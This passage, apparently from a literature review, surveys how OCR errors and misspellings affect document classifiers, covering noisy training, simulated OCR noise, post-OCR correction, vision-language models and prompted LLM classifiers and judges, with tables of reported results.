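With clean training text, the loss grew faster as errors accumulated. The classifier lost about 0.4 points for each additional percent of wrong words between 0 and 18 percent, and about 0.5 between 18 and 49 percent. This rate rose more in the two smaller collections that made up this one, from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.3 to 0.5. The Mie group had found the same pattern with SVMs on scanned Reuters stories. Experiments on good scans and on bad ones can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

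At 49 percent, training on noisy text recovered 13.5 of the 22.8 points that the classifier trained on clean text had lost. The gain depended on the amount of data, as the two smaller collections show. With 4,648 labelled relations, noisy training recovered 12 of 19 points and lowered the score on clean text by only 1.4 points. With 1,562, it recovered 2 of 23 points and lowered the score on clean text by 15 points. Agarwal and colleagues had expected noise to hurt small collections more, and here it did.

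The gain is probably larger than an archive could expect from its own scans. Jiang and colleagues took the errors in the training and test texts from the same dictionary. Unlike Vinciarelli's random errors, many of these misreadings appeared in both texts, so the classifier could learn them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that errors drawn word by word from a dictionary may not reflect the patterns in real digitised collections. They recommend noisy training text when the error rate is unknown, and consider a classifier trained on clean text good enough when about 10 to 20 percent of words are wrong. But that classifier lost 4 to 7 points at 18 percent, which would matter in many uses.

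The effect of length is harder to isolate. The closest thing to a test is Bagla and colleagues' comparison of reviews and sentences, which used the same models, noise and pair of categories for both. At 10 percent noise, BERT lost 5.6 points on the reviews and 7.1 on the sentences, and at 20 percent it lost 12.8 on both. The difference is much smaller than the repetition of words in longer texts would suggest. But the sentence collection had nearly three times as many training texts, which may have offset the disadvantage of being short. Long reviews may also have been cut off at the 512-token limit. Reviews often praise one thing and complain about another, so a damaged "not" or "but" can matter even in a long text.

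Much of the remaining disagreement has to do with how many words in a text indicate its category. A news story about grain may contain a dozen words that indicate its topic. A relation between two scientific terms may depend on a single phrase such as "composed of", or just on "in". In the study by Jiang and colleagues, part-whole relations were among those hurt most by heavy noise. A cosmetics label may show the brand name only once.

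Long texts can still be misclassified when the errors are themselves evidence for a category. The Korean pupils' essays averaged 629 characters, several times the length of a text message, yet typing errors at a rate of 3 to 4 percent were enough to make XLM-RoBERTa fail. BERT lost only 2.4 points on film reviews when typing errors affected 5 percent of their characters, because a misspelt review is no more likely to be positive than negative and BERT had seen the same errors in training.

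## 2018–2026: training on noisy text or correcting it

Developers whose documents contain errors can train a classifier on clean text and accept lower accuracy, train it on text with similar errors, or correct the documents before classifying them. Training on clean text takes no extra work, and the loss of accuracy is small when the categories are news topics. Training on text with similar errors is harder, because few organisations have noisy documents with category labels. Correction needs no new labels and helps search, but it can add words that the writer never used. Many researchers have measured how well a program corrects text, but few have run a classifier on the text before and after correction.

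### When the old documents are the noisy ones

In 2007 Agarwal and colleagues left out the case in which only the training text is noisy. Companies often face this case because their labelled documents are old files in poor condition, while their new ones are cleaner. Apostolova and Kreek tested it in *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (2018).

The researchers first examined real industry records with people who knew the data. Exports had cut some documents short, irrelevant text had got mixed into others, and some identical documents had conflicting labels. The researchers then reproduced these problems in the training data of three collections, keeping 30 percent of each collection clean for testing. The collections were 20 Newsgroups, about a million Yelp reviews classified by star rating, and a mixture of five kinds of text, such as news stories and grant abstracts, classified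 by source.

A single noise level controlled all the damage. At 50 percent, half of the training documents lost half their text, and half had irrelevant text mixed in. In half of the categories, half of the documents got a random label, and the researchers added randomly labeled copies of half of the documents. The share of original documents with a random label therefore grows faster than the noise level, from about 6 percent at 25 percent noise to 25 percent at 50 percent noise.

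The study gives the slope at which accuracy on the clean test documents fell as noise increased. Multiplying the slope by the noise level gives the approximate loss in percentage points:

| Classifier | Newsgroups, 25% noise | Newsgroups, 50% | Yelp, 25% | Yelp, 50% | Five sources, 25% | Five sources, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words SVM | 2.3 | 14 | 2 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
| fastText (averages word vectors) | 0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
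| Convolutional neural network | 6.8 | 31 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Apostolova and Kreek conclude that all the classifiers coped well with noise. The results at 25 percent noise fit that conclusion, but several losses at 50 percent are large. The neural network lost about 31 points on the newsgroups, where it had only about 660 training documents per category, and almost nothing on the two larger collections.

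They also scored each classifier by cross-validation on the damaged data, training on part of it and testing on the rest. Scores on the clean test documents averaged 11 percent higher than these at the 25 percent noise level and 25 percent higher at the 50 percent level. Part of the difference arises because a wrong label in the test part makes a correct answer count as an error. A company that checks its classifier only on its old files will therefore underestimate how well the classifier will do on cleaner documents.

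This damage included no misspellings or OCR errors, and the text and labels got worse together, so the study can't separate their effects. The closest evidence on OCR errors is Jiang and colleagues' SciBERT experiment, in which training on text with half its words wrong lowered performance on clean text by about 3 points.

### Adding OCR errors to clean text

A developer who has only clean labelled text can add errors to it. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, wanted to do this for software that grades Chinese pupils' essays from photographs of their handwriting. Paying people to copy out all the labelled training sentences and photograph them would have cost too much. They instead collected about 40,000 pairs of human and OCR transcripts. These pairs need no category labels, so the same set can serve many classification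 tasks. Their method has five steps:

1. A program aligns the pairs and counts how often the OCR software read each token as some other token, dropped it or inserted an extra one. To make a noisy copy of a sentence, it goes through the tokens and draws a replacement for each according to these frequencies. Most tokens stay as they are.
2. A second program blanks out one word at a time and records how much the classifier's answer changes. It then replaces the most influential words with words that the OCR software confuses with them.
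3. A neural network learns to turn clean sentences into OCR output, as if translating. This captures errors that affect several characters together. In one example, the Chinese for "the tortoise meditated" became "jet black box", probably because one misread character made a common word for "jet black" the likeliest reading of the next.
4. The classifier, already fine-tuned on clean text, processes every clean sentence and its noisy copies. The program keeps the copies whose internal vectors differ most from those of the clean sentence, and repeats this choice in every round of training.
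5. The classifier trains on the clean sentences and the selected copies, minimising

α · (classification error) + (1 − α) · (distance between its outputs for the clean and noisy versions)

The second term penalises the classifier for changing its prediction when only the spelling has changed. A smaller α gives this penalty more weight.

To test the method on real errors, Xu and colleagues had more than 20 people write out about 2,060 sentences by hand, and ran two commercial OCR engines on photographs of them. The classifier, a Chinese version of BERT, had to detect metaphor, personification or parallelism. These are its F1 scores with the worse engine, which had an error rate of 6.1 percent:

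| Training text | Test text | Metaphor | Personification | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 86.4% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Clean | OCR | 83.8% | 77.7% | 65.9% |
| Clean plus random errors | OCR | 85.4% | 79.3% | 70.2% |
| Full method | OCR | 87.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| Full method | Clean | 88.7% | 85.7% | 76.6% |

The full method improved classification of real OCR text by 3 to 9 points. It also added 2 to 3 points on clean text, so part of the gain probably comes from having more varied training examples. The test sets were small. Only 48 sentences contained parallelism, and the 9-point gain in detecting it came largely from finding 35 of them instead of 29.

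Random errors produced a little under half of the gain. Using all three kinds of simulated error without steps 4 and 5 (selecting difficult copies and penalising changed answers) did no better than random errors on metaphor and personification, but 1.7 points better on parallelism. Much of the advantage therefore came from those two steps. Xu and colleagues did not apply them to random errors, so it is unclear how much the realism of the errors mattered.

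### Random errors and real ones

Realistic errors made a much bigger difference in a study of correction. In *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026) studied scanned technical reports that mix the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Letters such as "a", "e" and "o" look the same in both, but computers store them as different characters. If OCR software picks the wrong alphabet, the word looks right to a reader but matches nothing in a dictionary or a classifier's vocabulary.

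They trained ByT5, a language model that reads text byte by byte instead of in tokens, to turn noisy lines into clean ones. They then tested it on 5,204 lines from real scans:

| Errors in the training text | CER after correction | Change in CER |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.78% | – |
| Random visual errors | 6.19% | 7.1% worse |
| Confusions between the alphabets | 4.91% | 15.1% better |
| Confusions as frequent as in real scans, plus training on reports and a limit on edits | 3.69% | 36.2% better |

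The second and third rows differ only in the type of error, so that difference explains why one model harmed the text and the other improved it. The last row combines several changes, and its result may be too favourable because the researchers took the frequency of each confusion from 359 errors in the test lines themselves.

Ochilov and colleagues measured correction and did not run a classifier. Training on random errors may be riskier for a corrector than for a classifier, because a corrector has to write out the whole text and any wrong pattern it learns shows up in the output. A classifier gives one label per document, and even unrealistic errors can teach it not to depend on a single word.

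A corrector trained on one OCR engine's errors may not suit another engine, so an archive that changes its OCR software may have to retrain its corrector. Singh (2026), in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, trained ByT5 on 6,000 pairs of clean Hindi text and output from the EasyOCR engine. On clean images, the corrector lowered EasyOCR's character error rate from 2.8 to 2.6 percent but raised that of a newer system, DeepSeek-OCR, from 3.6 to 5.6 percent. On blurred and low-resolution images, it raised EasyOCR's character error rate too, although a measure that compares character n-grams improved.

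### Does correction help the classifier?

A corrector that favours the words a classifier weights most heavily, as Mackovski's did in 2001, can introduce words that were not in the original document. For example, if OCR software misreads "treat" as "theat", the corrector may choose "wheat" over "treat" and "cheat", which are also one edit away, because the classifier gives "wheat" more weight. Vinciarelli thought false words did more harm than lost ones. Mackovski's abstract describes the corrector as a way to improve categorisation but gives no scores.

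Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026) tested the effect on classification directly in *The Signal in the Noise*. They used logistic regression, trained on clean text, to classify 10,000 titles and abstracts from coronavirus papers as prevention, treatment or epidemiology. Logistic regression adds up word weights much as a linear SVM does.

Their corrector looks for known words within two edits of an unknown one and scores them by how common they are and how well they fit the neighbouring words. It makes a change only if the best candidate scores clearly higher than the original. It turns "remdesivlr" into "remdesivir" but leaves very short words and codes such as "IL-6" alone. The macroaveraged F1 scores were:

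| Test text | F1 |
|---|---|
| Clean | 77.32% |
| With simulated OCR errors | 76.54% |
| With simulated errors, then corrected | 77.17% |
| Clean, passed through the corrector | 77.21% |

The simulated noise was mild, damaging about 7.5 percent of four-letter words and 5 percent of nine-letter ones. It lowered the score by only 0.8 points, and correction recovered 0.63 points, about four-fifths of the loss. Correcting clean text lowered the score by 0.11 points. If those figures hold for a mixed collection, correcting every document raises the overall score only when more than about 15 percent of the documents are noisy.

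The same corrector made little or no difference to BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, when tested on 103 real abstracts from the same collection. A single abstract changes accuracy by about one point, so the test was too small to detect a gain of 0.6 points.

### Language models as correctors

Language models can correct more errors because they use the whole passage as context. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compared systems from four teams on 740 passages from old newspapers and books in English, French and German. The systems received the OCR text but not the page image. The scoring ignored capitalization and punctuation, as many word-based classifiers do.

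| System | Characters wrong | Share of passages improved minus share made worse |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.26% | – |
| Fine-tuned on the competition's data (University of La Rochelle) | 1.76% | 36% |
| Prompted without further training (British Library) | 1.06% | 70% |
| Trained on historical text, then fine-tuned (French national library and Mistral AI) | 0.50% | 90% |

If character errors are independent, the best system raises the chance that an eight-letter word has no errors from 83 to 96 percent, which helps someone searching for a name. A topic classifier has less to gain, since the Mie group's linear SVM lost only 1.3 points when character errors rose from 0.7 to 4 percent. Ehrmann and colleagues designed the scoring for search and did not test classification.

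Correction can also make text worse, especially when the text has few errors. In French, a fourth team's prompted model raised the share of wrong characters from 1.76 to 1.85 percent. It improved far more passages than it made worse, so it must have severely damaged a few. As a safeguard, this team rejected any output that was less than 0.35 or more than 2.8 times as long as the original. The winning team had a program flag suspicious corrections and retry them up to three times, which reduced the flagged share from 42 to 6 percent.

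Smaller models seem more likely to invent text. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), the best combination of OCR and a language model reached a character error rate of 1.53 percent on historical newspapers, but smaller models tended to add text instead of repairing it. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025), every open-source model raised the error rates of handwriting transcripts. On the Uzbek reports, a general language model with 7 billion parameters lowered the overall error rate by 7.6 percent but introduced 1,132 new errors, compared with 84 for the best version of ByT5. In many of these errors, the model had rewritten codes such as "KMK 2.01.03-19" as if they were misspelt words. A classifier might use such codes to recognise a type of report.

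*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) reports significantly better answers when a language model corrected the OCR text first. This is weak evidence that correction helps classification, which depends less on individual words than question answering does.

### Better OCR in the first place

An archive that still has its page images can run newer OCR software on them. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, measured how this affects classification. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letter, invoice and scientific report. Larson and Leach ran two OCR engines on all of it, the free Tesseract and Amazon's Textract. They trained the same classifiers separately on each engine's text and tested them on text from the same engine, so the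 training and test text had the same kind of noise.

| Classifier | Tesseract text | Textract text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with tf-idf | 82.0% | 90.2% | 8.3 |
| BERT | 86.7% | 92.5% | 5.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.5% | 92.5% | 6.0 |
| LayoutLM (also uses each word's position on the page) | 89.4% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

The SVM classified about 3,300 more of the 40,000 test pages correctly. About 10.5 percent of the labels in the collection are wrong, but the gains were nearly the same after Larson and Leach corrected them. This is the strongest evidence that better text improves classification. It also shows that matched training does not fully make up for poor OCR, presumably because some misreadings are too irregular to learn and some words are missing.

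The gains are much larger than the early studies of topics would suggest. One likely reason is that a document's type can depend on only a few words. A heading or table may identify a page as an invoice, and forms and file folders contain little running text to make up for a misread word. The two engines also order and group lines differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misread characters. Line order probably explains little of the SVM's gain, however, since its bag-of-words input doesn't preserve order.

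### Reading the page image directly

Vision-language models can replace OCR software, either by transcribing the page for a text classifier or by classifying the page image directly.

Multimodal language models often transcribe poor images much more accurately than conventional OCR software. Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, tested three small vision-language models on 60 phone photographs of printed ultrasound reports. The models had character error rates of 3 to 4 percent, compared with 19 percent for Tesseract, but took 11 to 67 seconds per image, while Tesseract took less than one. Greif, Griesshaber and Greif (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition*, gave a model both the OCR text and the page image so that it could check doubtful words against the image. On 30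 pages of old German city directories, this left fewer than 1 percent of characters wrong.

Their failures can be extreme. On blurred Hindi images, DeepSeek-OCR had a median error rate of 1.5 percent, the lowest of any system Singh tested, but a mean of 74 percent. In about 2 percent of cases it got stuck repeating itself, and one output was 71 times as long as the correct text. In a bag-of-words representation, a phrase repeated that often would outweigh everything else on the page. Neither Singh nor the other two groups ran a classifier on the transcripts.

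Heyne, Frikel and Riccio (2026), in *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification*, compared classification from images with classification from OCR text. They gave 40,000 RVL-CDIP test pages to two related models with 32 billion parameters each, neither fine-tuned for the task. One classified 75 percent of the pages correctly from their images, and the other classified 55 percent correctly from Tesseract's text alone. In an earlier test cited in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 classified 61.8 percent of a subset correctly from OCR text and 69.9 percent when it also had the images.

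OCR errors probably explain only part of these gaps. An image also shows layout, handwriting and pictures, which even perfect OCR text would leave out. In Heyne and colleagues' comparison, the image model's lead in F1 was largest for file folders (0.76 against 0.29), advertisements (0.89 against 0.46) and handwritten pages (0.75 against 0.38), and small for scientific publications (0.89 against 0.81), which are full of text. The text model also used the weaker of the two OCR engines that Larson and Leach compared.

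Donut, a smaller model that reads page images and had been fine-tuned on this collection, scored 95 percent. Some of that score depends on the collection, because most of its pages carry lawsuit identification codes that are associated with the labels. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, the public version of Donut fell from 95 to 84 percent. Image-only classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP also lost up to 28 points on documents from other sources, while text classifiers lost 3 to 4.

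Some companies already use images to sort pages. *Operationalizing Document AI* (2026) describes a production system that compares each page with sample images of known types. This comparison alone is 92 percent accurate, and the system sends the uncertain 4 percent of pages to a larger vision-language model. OCR errors can't affect the sorting in such a system. But judging by the losses on RVL-CDIP, a developer who switches from text to images should test the classifier on pages from a new source before relying on it.

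## From 2023: prompted large language models as classifiers

Almost every classifier described so far learned its categories from labelled examples. Since 2023, developers have often skipped that step by giving a large language model a list of categories and a text, and having it write the name of a category. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which describes the model's role, lists every valid category, gives instructions for answering, and then presents a message such as "Set an alarm for 7am". Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the prompt contains no labelled examples. In few-shot classification, it contains a handful.

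A bag-of-words classifier uses only the words in its training documents, so it ignores an unfamiliar string such as "wbeat". A prompted model isn't trained for the task, so its vocabulary isn't limited in this way. It learned from a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, where people often misspell and abbreviate. That text probably contains "recieved" and "gr8" often enough for the model to connect them with the standard words.

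In the earlier experiments, the best remedy was to train on text with similar errors. That is not possible with a prompted model, which has no training set for the task, but a developer can choose another model, change the prompt, or correct the text first.

### Recovering the intended word

Context often shows which word a writer meant. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) tested this on words that can be confused when their inner letters are scrambled, such as "form" and "from". Only 1,372 of the about 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, can be confused with another word in this way. When Sperduti and Moreo hid these words in the 2.55 million sentences that contain them, BERT chose the right candidate 96.6 percent of the time.

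This test is favourable because the rest of each sentence was spelled correctly, whereas the context in a badly typed message contains errors too. Context may also matter less to larger models than the test implies. Wang and colleagues (2025), whom Sperduti and Moreo cite, found that a scrambled word's shape helped large language models understand it more than its context did.

The kind of damage matters because language models process text as subword tokens. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B kept its accuracy above 90 percent when words were split in odd places, such as "apple" into "app" and "le". Accuracy dropped sharply when inserted characters merged with a word's letters into one token. A split leaves the original letters in recognisable pieces, whereas a merged token may have nothing to do with the word, much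 as BERT's tokeniser produced "rat" from "rathee".

### Typing errors, task by task

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of typing errors. It covers 18 open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, in up to 12 languages. Its program, MulTypo, imitates a typist's errors. MulTypo replaces a letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard, swaps two letters only if different hands type them, and never changes numbers or the first letter of a word. People who judged 15 English sentences from MulTypo found 10 natural on average, compared with about 5 from a program that ignored the keyboard.

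Only one of the tasks is classification in the sense used here. The task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives scores for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, tested in English, French, German and Hindi with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Random guessing | 10% of words misspelt | 40% | 70% |
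|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 33 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 25 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Knowledge questions | 25 | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| Maths problems | near 0 | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Translation | – | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the classification task is comparatively robust. Averaged over languages, the Qwen models scored almost the same on it with 10 percent of words misspelt as with none. The task looks less robust at higher rates. Between 10 and 70 percent, the classification score fell by 12.6 points, from 22.5 points above guessing to 9.9, while the maths score fell by 15.0. The classification score started fairly close to guessing and so couldn't fall very far, which makes the task look more robust than it is.

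The SVMs of Agarwal and colleagues lost much less performance on Reuters topics, but that doesn't show that SVMs handle misspelt text better. Misspellings do less harm in topic classification because a long news story repeats its topic, while the relation between two sentences can depend on a single word such as "not".

If models cope with typing errors because they have seen them before, realistic errors should do less harm than random ones. This was clearly true for maths, where the Gemma model scored 38.8 with MulTypo's realistic errors and 12.0 with the simpler program's random ones at a 70 percent error rate. For classification, the scores were 43.2 and 40.7, and at a 10 percent error rate the realistic errors did very slightly more harm. On this evidence, familiarity with real typing errors is a weak explanation of how these models classify text that contains them.

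Across all five tasks together, with 10 percent of words misspelt, Gemma models lost 9.9 percent of their score at the smallest size and 3.7 percent at the largest. The Qwen models showed no such trend with size. Losses were smallest, or close to it, in English, while the Gemma models lost 11.9 percent in Russian and 10.6 percent in Bengali. Adding more worked examples to the prompt generally raised the scores of the multilingual models but left the loss from typing errors about the same.

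Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, looked at a language in which a slip of the finger has larger consequences. Japanese typists usually enter a word in Roman letters, and software converts it into Japanese characters. Someone who means "sanka" (participation) but types "sanak" gets a meaningless string. Mibayashi and Ohshima gave eleven models 384 multiple-choice questions and put errors into about 10 percent of the characters or words that each kind of error could affect:

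| Error in the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys in the wrong order | 56.2% |
| Wrong key | 54.2% |
| Another word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Letters and digits in the wide Japanese form | 61.0% |

Choosing a wrong key lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, or about 26 of the 384 questions. Replacing a word with another of the same sound barely lowered it, even when "currently" became "original sin" (both are "genzai"). The small losses in the last three rows could reflect how little text changed. The program could swap only words on a prepared list, and many questions may have contained few or none of them. The errors in English words and in letter width could also be introduced only in certain text. The same-sound result is therefore at most weak evidence against Vinciarelli's view that false words do more harm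 than lost ones.

Multiple-choice questions resemble classification only in that the model picks from a fixed list. Ganesh and colleagues ran a test closer to the work of a call centre or voice assistant. They had 41 small open models classify messages that averaged about 7 to 12 words, using datasets with between 7 and 150 categories. Typing errors reduced the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct nearly nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though this ratio is uncertain because it comes from a single random draw of errors. The older model was more accurate on clean text, so a developer who chooses a model by its clean scores can end up with the one more sensitive to errors. Lower-casing the messages did not reduce accuracy.

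The accuracy gained by fine-tuning on clean text may disappear when the text is noisy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares Laya, a model fine-tuned on clean examples, with Jev, which apparently had no such training. On clean text, Laya was 2.3 points more accurate in Portuguese and 1.2 points in English. On noisy text, the results ranged from Laya being 0.5 points more accurate to Jev being 2.7 points more accurate. Typing errors in 10 percent of words, or a mixture of errors, lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average.

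Losses of that size can still matter to a company that automates only the confident decisions. It might choose a confidence threshold so that 95 percent of the accepted decisions are right, and send those below the threshold to a person. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* finds that a threshold set on clean text no longer gives that accuracy on noisy text, because the added errors fall among the accepted decisions. If accuracy on 1,000 accepted decisions drops by two points, the number of unchecked mistakes rises from 50 to 70.

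### Personal data in misspelt text

None of these tests puts a prompted model beside the tools it might replace. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, did so for programs that find personal data, such as names and card numbers, so that a company can remove them. The task is extraction, though each program also has to assign what it finds to a category. Zafar and Nowaczyk compared three:

- spaCy, a software library whose trained model labels names and places.
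- Presidio, a Microsoft tool that adds fixed patterns, for example for the format of a US social security number.
- Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that received an instruction and no examples.

They wrote 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones of seven kinds, including run-on sentences, chatty messages and misspelt ones like "my name is jonh smth i live in san franciso". The F1 scores were:

| Program | Tidy text | Misspelt text | All seven kinds of messy text |
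|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.921 | 0.869 | 0.848 |
| Presidio | 0.818 | 0.659 | 0.762 |
| spaCy | 0.755 | 0.522 | 0.691 |

On misspelt text, the language model lost 0.05 and the other two lost 0.16 and 0.23. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a prompted model handles misspelling better than older tools. Over all seven kinds of messy text, though, the language model lost slightly more than either of the other two.

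The measured gap between the programs is probably wider than the real one. Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each program only on the types of data it fully supports, which for spaCy meant names and places. Places were the hardest type for all three programs on messy text. The language model's score also includes phone numbers and internet addresses, whose formats make them easier to spot. The 80 misspelt examples also came from only eight templates.

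The language model also labelled many credit card numbers as social security numbers, so the share of card numbers it found and labelled correctly fell from 100 percent in tidy text to 54 percent in messy text. The evaluation program could not read the model's output for 14 of the 560 messy examples. An SVM always returns a score, but a prompted model can give an answer that isn't one of the allowed labels, so the developer has to decide how to handle those cases.

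### Noise that pushes errors one way

Researchers also use language models as judges that classify other text, for instance by whether it relies on a social stereotype. Ryu and colleagues tested whether noise changes these judgments. Each item describes two named people and asks a loaded question. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. A language model wrote a response to each item, and the judge classified the response as picking one person, the other, or neither, which counts as neutral.

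There were 3,822 responses, and four judges read each of them clean and then with typing errors in about 30 percent of the words. Ryu and colleagues consider that rate close to real user text. They compared each judge only with its own verdicts on the clean versions:

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | From neutral to picking a person | From picking a person to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
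| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

The remaining changes were switches from favouring one person to favouring the other. Llama's changes between neutral and biased were almost all from neutral to biased. On clean text, it judged 44.8 percent of the responses to favour a person. With typing errors, that share rises to about 51 percent, although the meaning of the responses was the same. GPT-5.4's errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so its share would move by less than 0.2 percentage points.

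Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to read the whole response to call it neutral, while a legible fragment is enough to pick a side. In their example, the response says that there is no information about one employee's stamina, and then names that employee. With "don't" misspelt as "don'r" and "information" as "informatiom", the name may be the strongest evidence left. But they accept that a judge might just be matching a misspelt name to the most similar option, which would have little to do with stereotypes.

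The experiment also measures only whether a verdict is stable, not whether the verdict on the clean text was right. It doesn't check whether the person picked is the one the stereotype would target, so "fabricated bias", the paper's term, means only that the judge stopped being neutral. All 3,822 items come from 42 questions with different names, but that repetition doesn't explain the result for Llama. When Ryu and colleagues combined typing errors with informal spelling and missing punctuation, changes towards picking a person outnumbered changes away from it in 41 of the 42 questions and tied in the other.

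With the same mixture, the four judges together changed 102 verdicts from neutral to biased on religion and 101 on disability, but only 39 on gender. Most of these changes came from the two fragile judges.

Vinciarelli's noisy stories had the opposite effect. His SVMs missed more of the stories that belonged to a topic, while precision held up, whereas the Llama judge tended to give a definite answer when it had less evidence. In both cases, the drop in accuracy doesn't show the direction of the new errors, which matters to anyone who uses a classifier to count things. A hundred errors cancel out in the totals if they split evenly between the two directions, but not if they all go one way.

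### OCR text

*Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (Dobranić, Munda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lean, though its results don't show how much of that lean came from noise. Four prompted models read uncorrected OCR text from Slovene newspapers published before the First World War and judged whether the papers wrote positively, negatively or neutrally about groups such as Germans or Spaniards. The study checked the models' judgements against 371 mentions that people had labelled.

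The best model, adapted to Slovene, classified 69.5 percent of the mentions correctly. Labelling every mention neutral would have scored 77 percent, since 287 of them were neutral. The model found 33 of the 44 negative mentions but only 12 of the 40 positive ones. Its precision on negative mentions was 35 percent, which means it labelled about 94 mentions negative, so a historian who relied on its totals would count about twice as many negative mentions as the papers contained.

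The models had no corrected copy of the newspapers to run on, so OCR errors, old-fashioned Slovene and the difficulty of the question all remain possible causes. The test set also leaves out 29 mentions that people could not label because of errors in preparing the text, and those were presumably among the most damaged.

Wu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models*, tested models on the simpler task of deciding whether a page contains any Latin and, if so, identifying the Latin words. They used 724 pages from eighteenth-century books, after another language model had corrected the OCR text. On the yes-or-no question, the best text-only model reached an F1 of 97.9 percent. Lingua, a program that recognises languages by character n-grams as Cavnar and Trenkle's did, reached 92.6 percent. Always answering "yes" would score 90 percent, because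 594 of the pages contain Latin.

Wu and colleagues also report that uncorrected OCR text lowered the text-only models' scores by more than 14 points on at least one of the two tasks. This is the closest result to a direct measurement of how OCR errors affect a prompted classifier. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers had also corrected the reference passages. A model that copied a misread Latin word from the OCR text could fail to match the reference, although the scoring tolerated small differences.

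More work exists on question answering, which is not classification. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, gave six models passages from old documents, once as OCR text and once as corrected text, and asked factual questions about them. They counted how often the response contained the correct answer. The strongest model on this measure, with 72 billion parameters, fell from 60.0 to 54.3 percent in English and from 57.6 to 46.1 percent in French. On average 10 percent of the characters were wrong in English and 5 percent in French, so the larger loss came with the cleaner text. The two sets differ in too many ways to explain this. (The German figures are worse still, but native speakers rated the correctness of the German answers at 1.6 out of 5.)

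A classifier would probably lose less than this on the same pages. The answer to a factual question is usually a name or date of two or three words, and a passage may give it only once. A model that finds the right place but copies a misread name gets no credit. A classifier answers with a category name from the prompt, so it can't copy an OCR error into its answer. When answers were scored by meaning instead of exact wording, no model lost more than about 5 percent in English or 2 percent in French.

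Character error rates may also miss the errors that most reduce these models' performance. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) inserts spaces within words at eleven levels, from clean text to text with every letter separate. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.0 Flash did worst at a moderate level, which the paper describes as typical of OCR, and recovered when every letter was separate. The other five model families did not show this pattern consistently. The tasks involved finding passages, so the pattern may not hold for classification.

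No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary OCR quality in steps and measure how accurately a prompted model classifies the documents. Heyne and colleagues' 55 percent on tobacco-industry pages is based on text from one OCR engine, with no better text for comparison. For the related task of extracting dates and amounts from forms, *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) calls the effect of OCR quality "particularly under-characterized" and sets out to compare the output of three engines with correct text.

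The Mie group's method of printing and rescanning would suit the missing experiment, but their Reuters stories would be a poor choice. The collection has been public for decades, so the stories and their topics may be in a large language model's training data, and the model could then classify a damaged story from memory instead of from its text.
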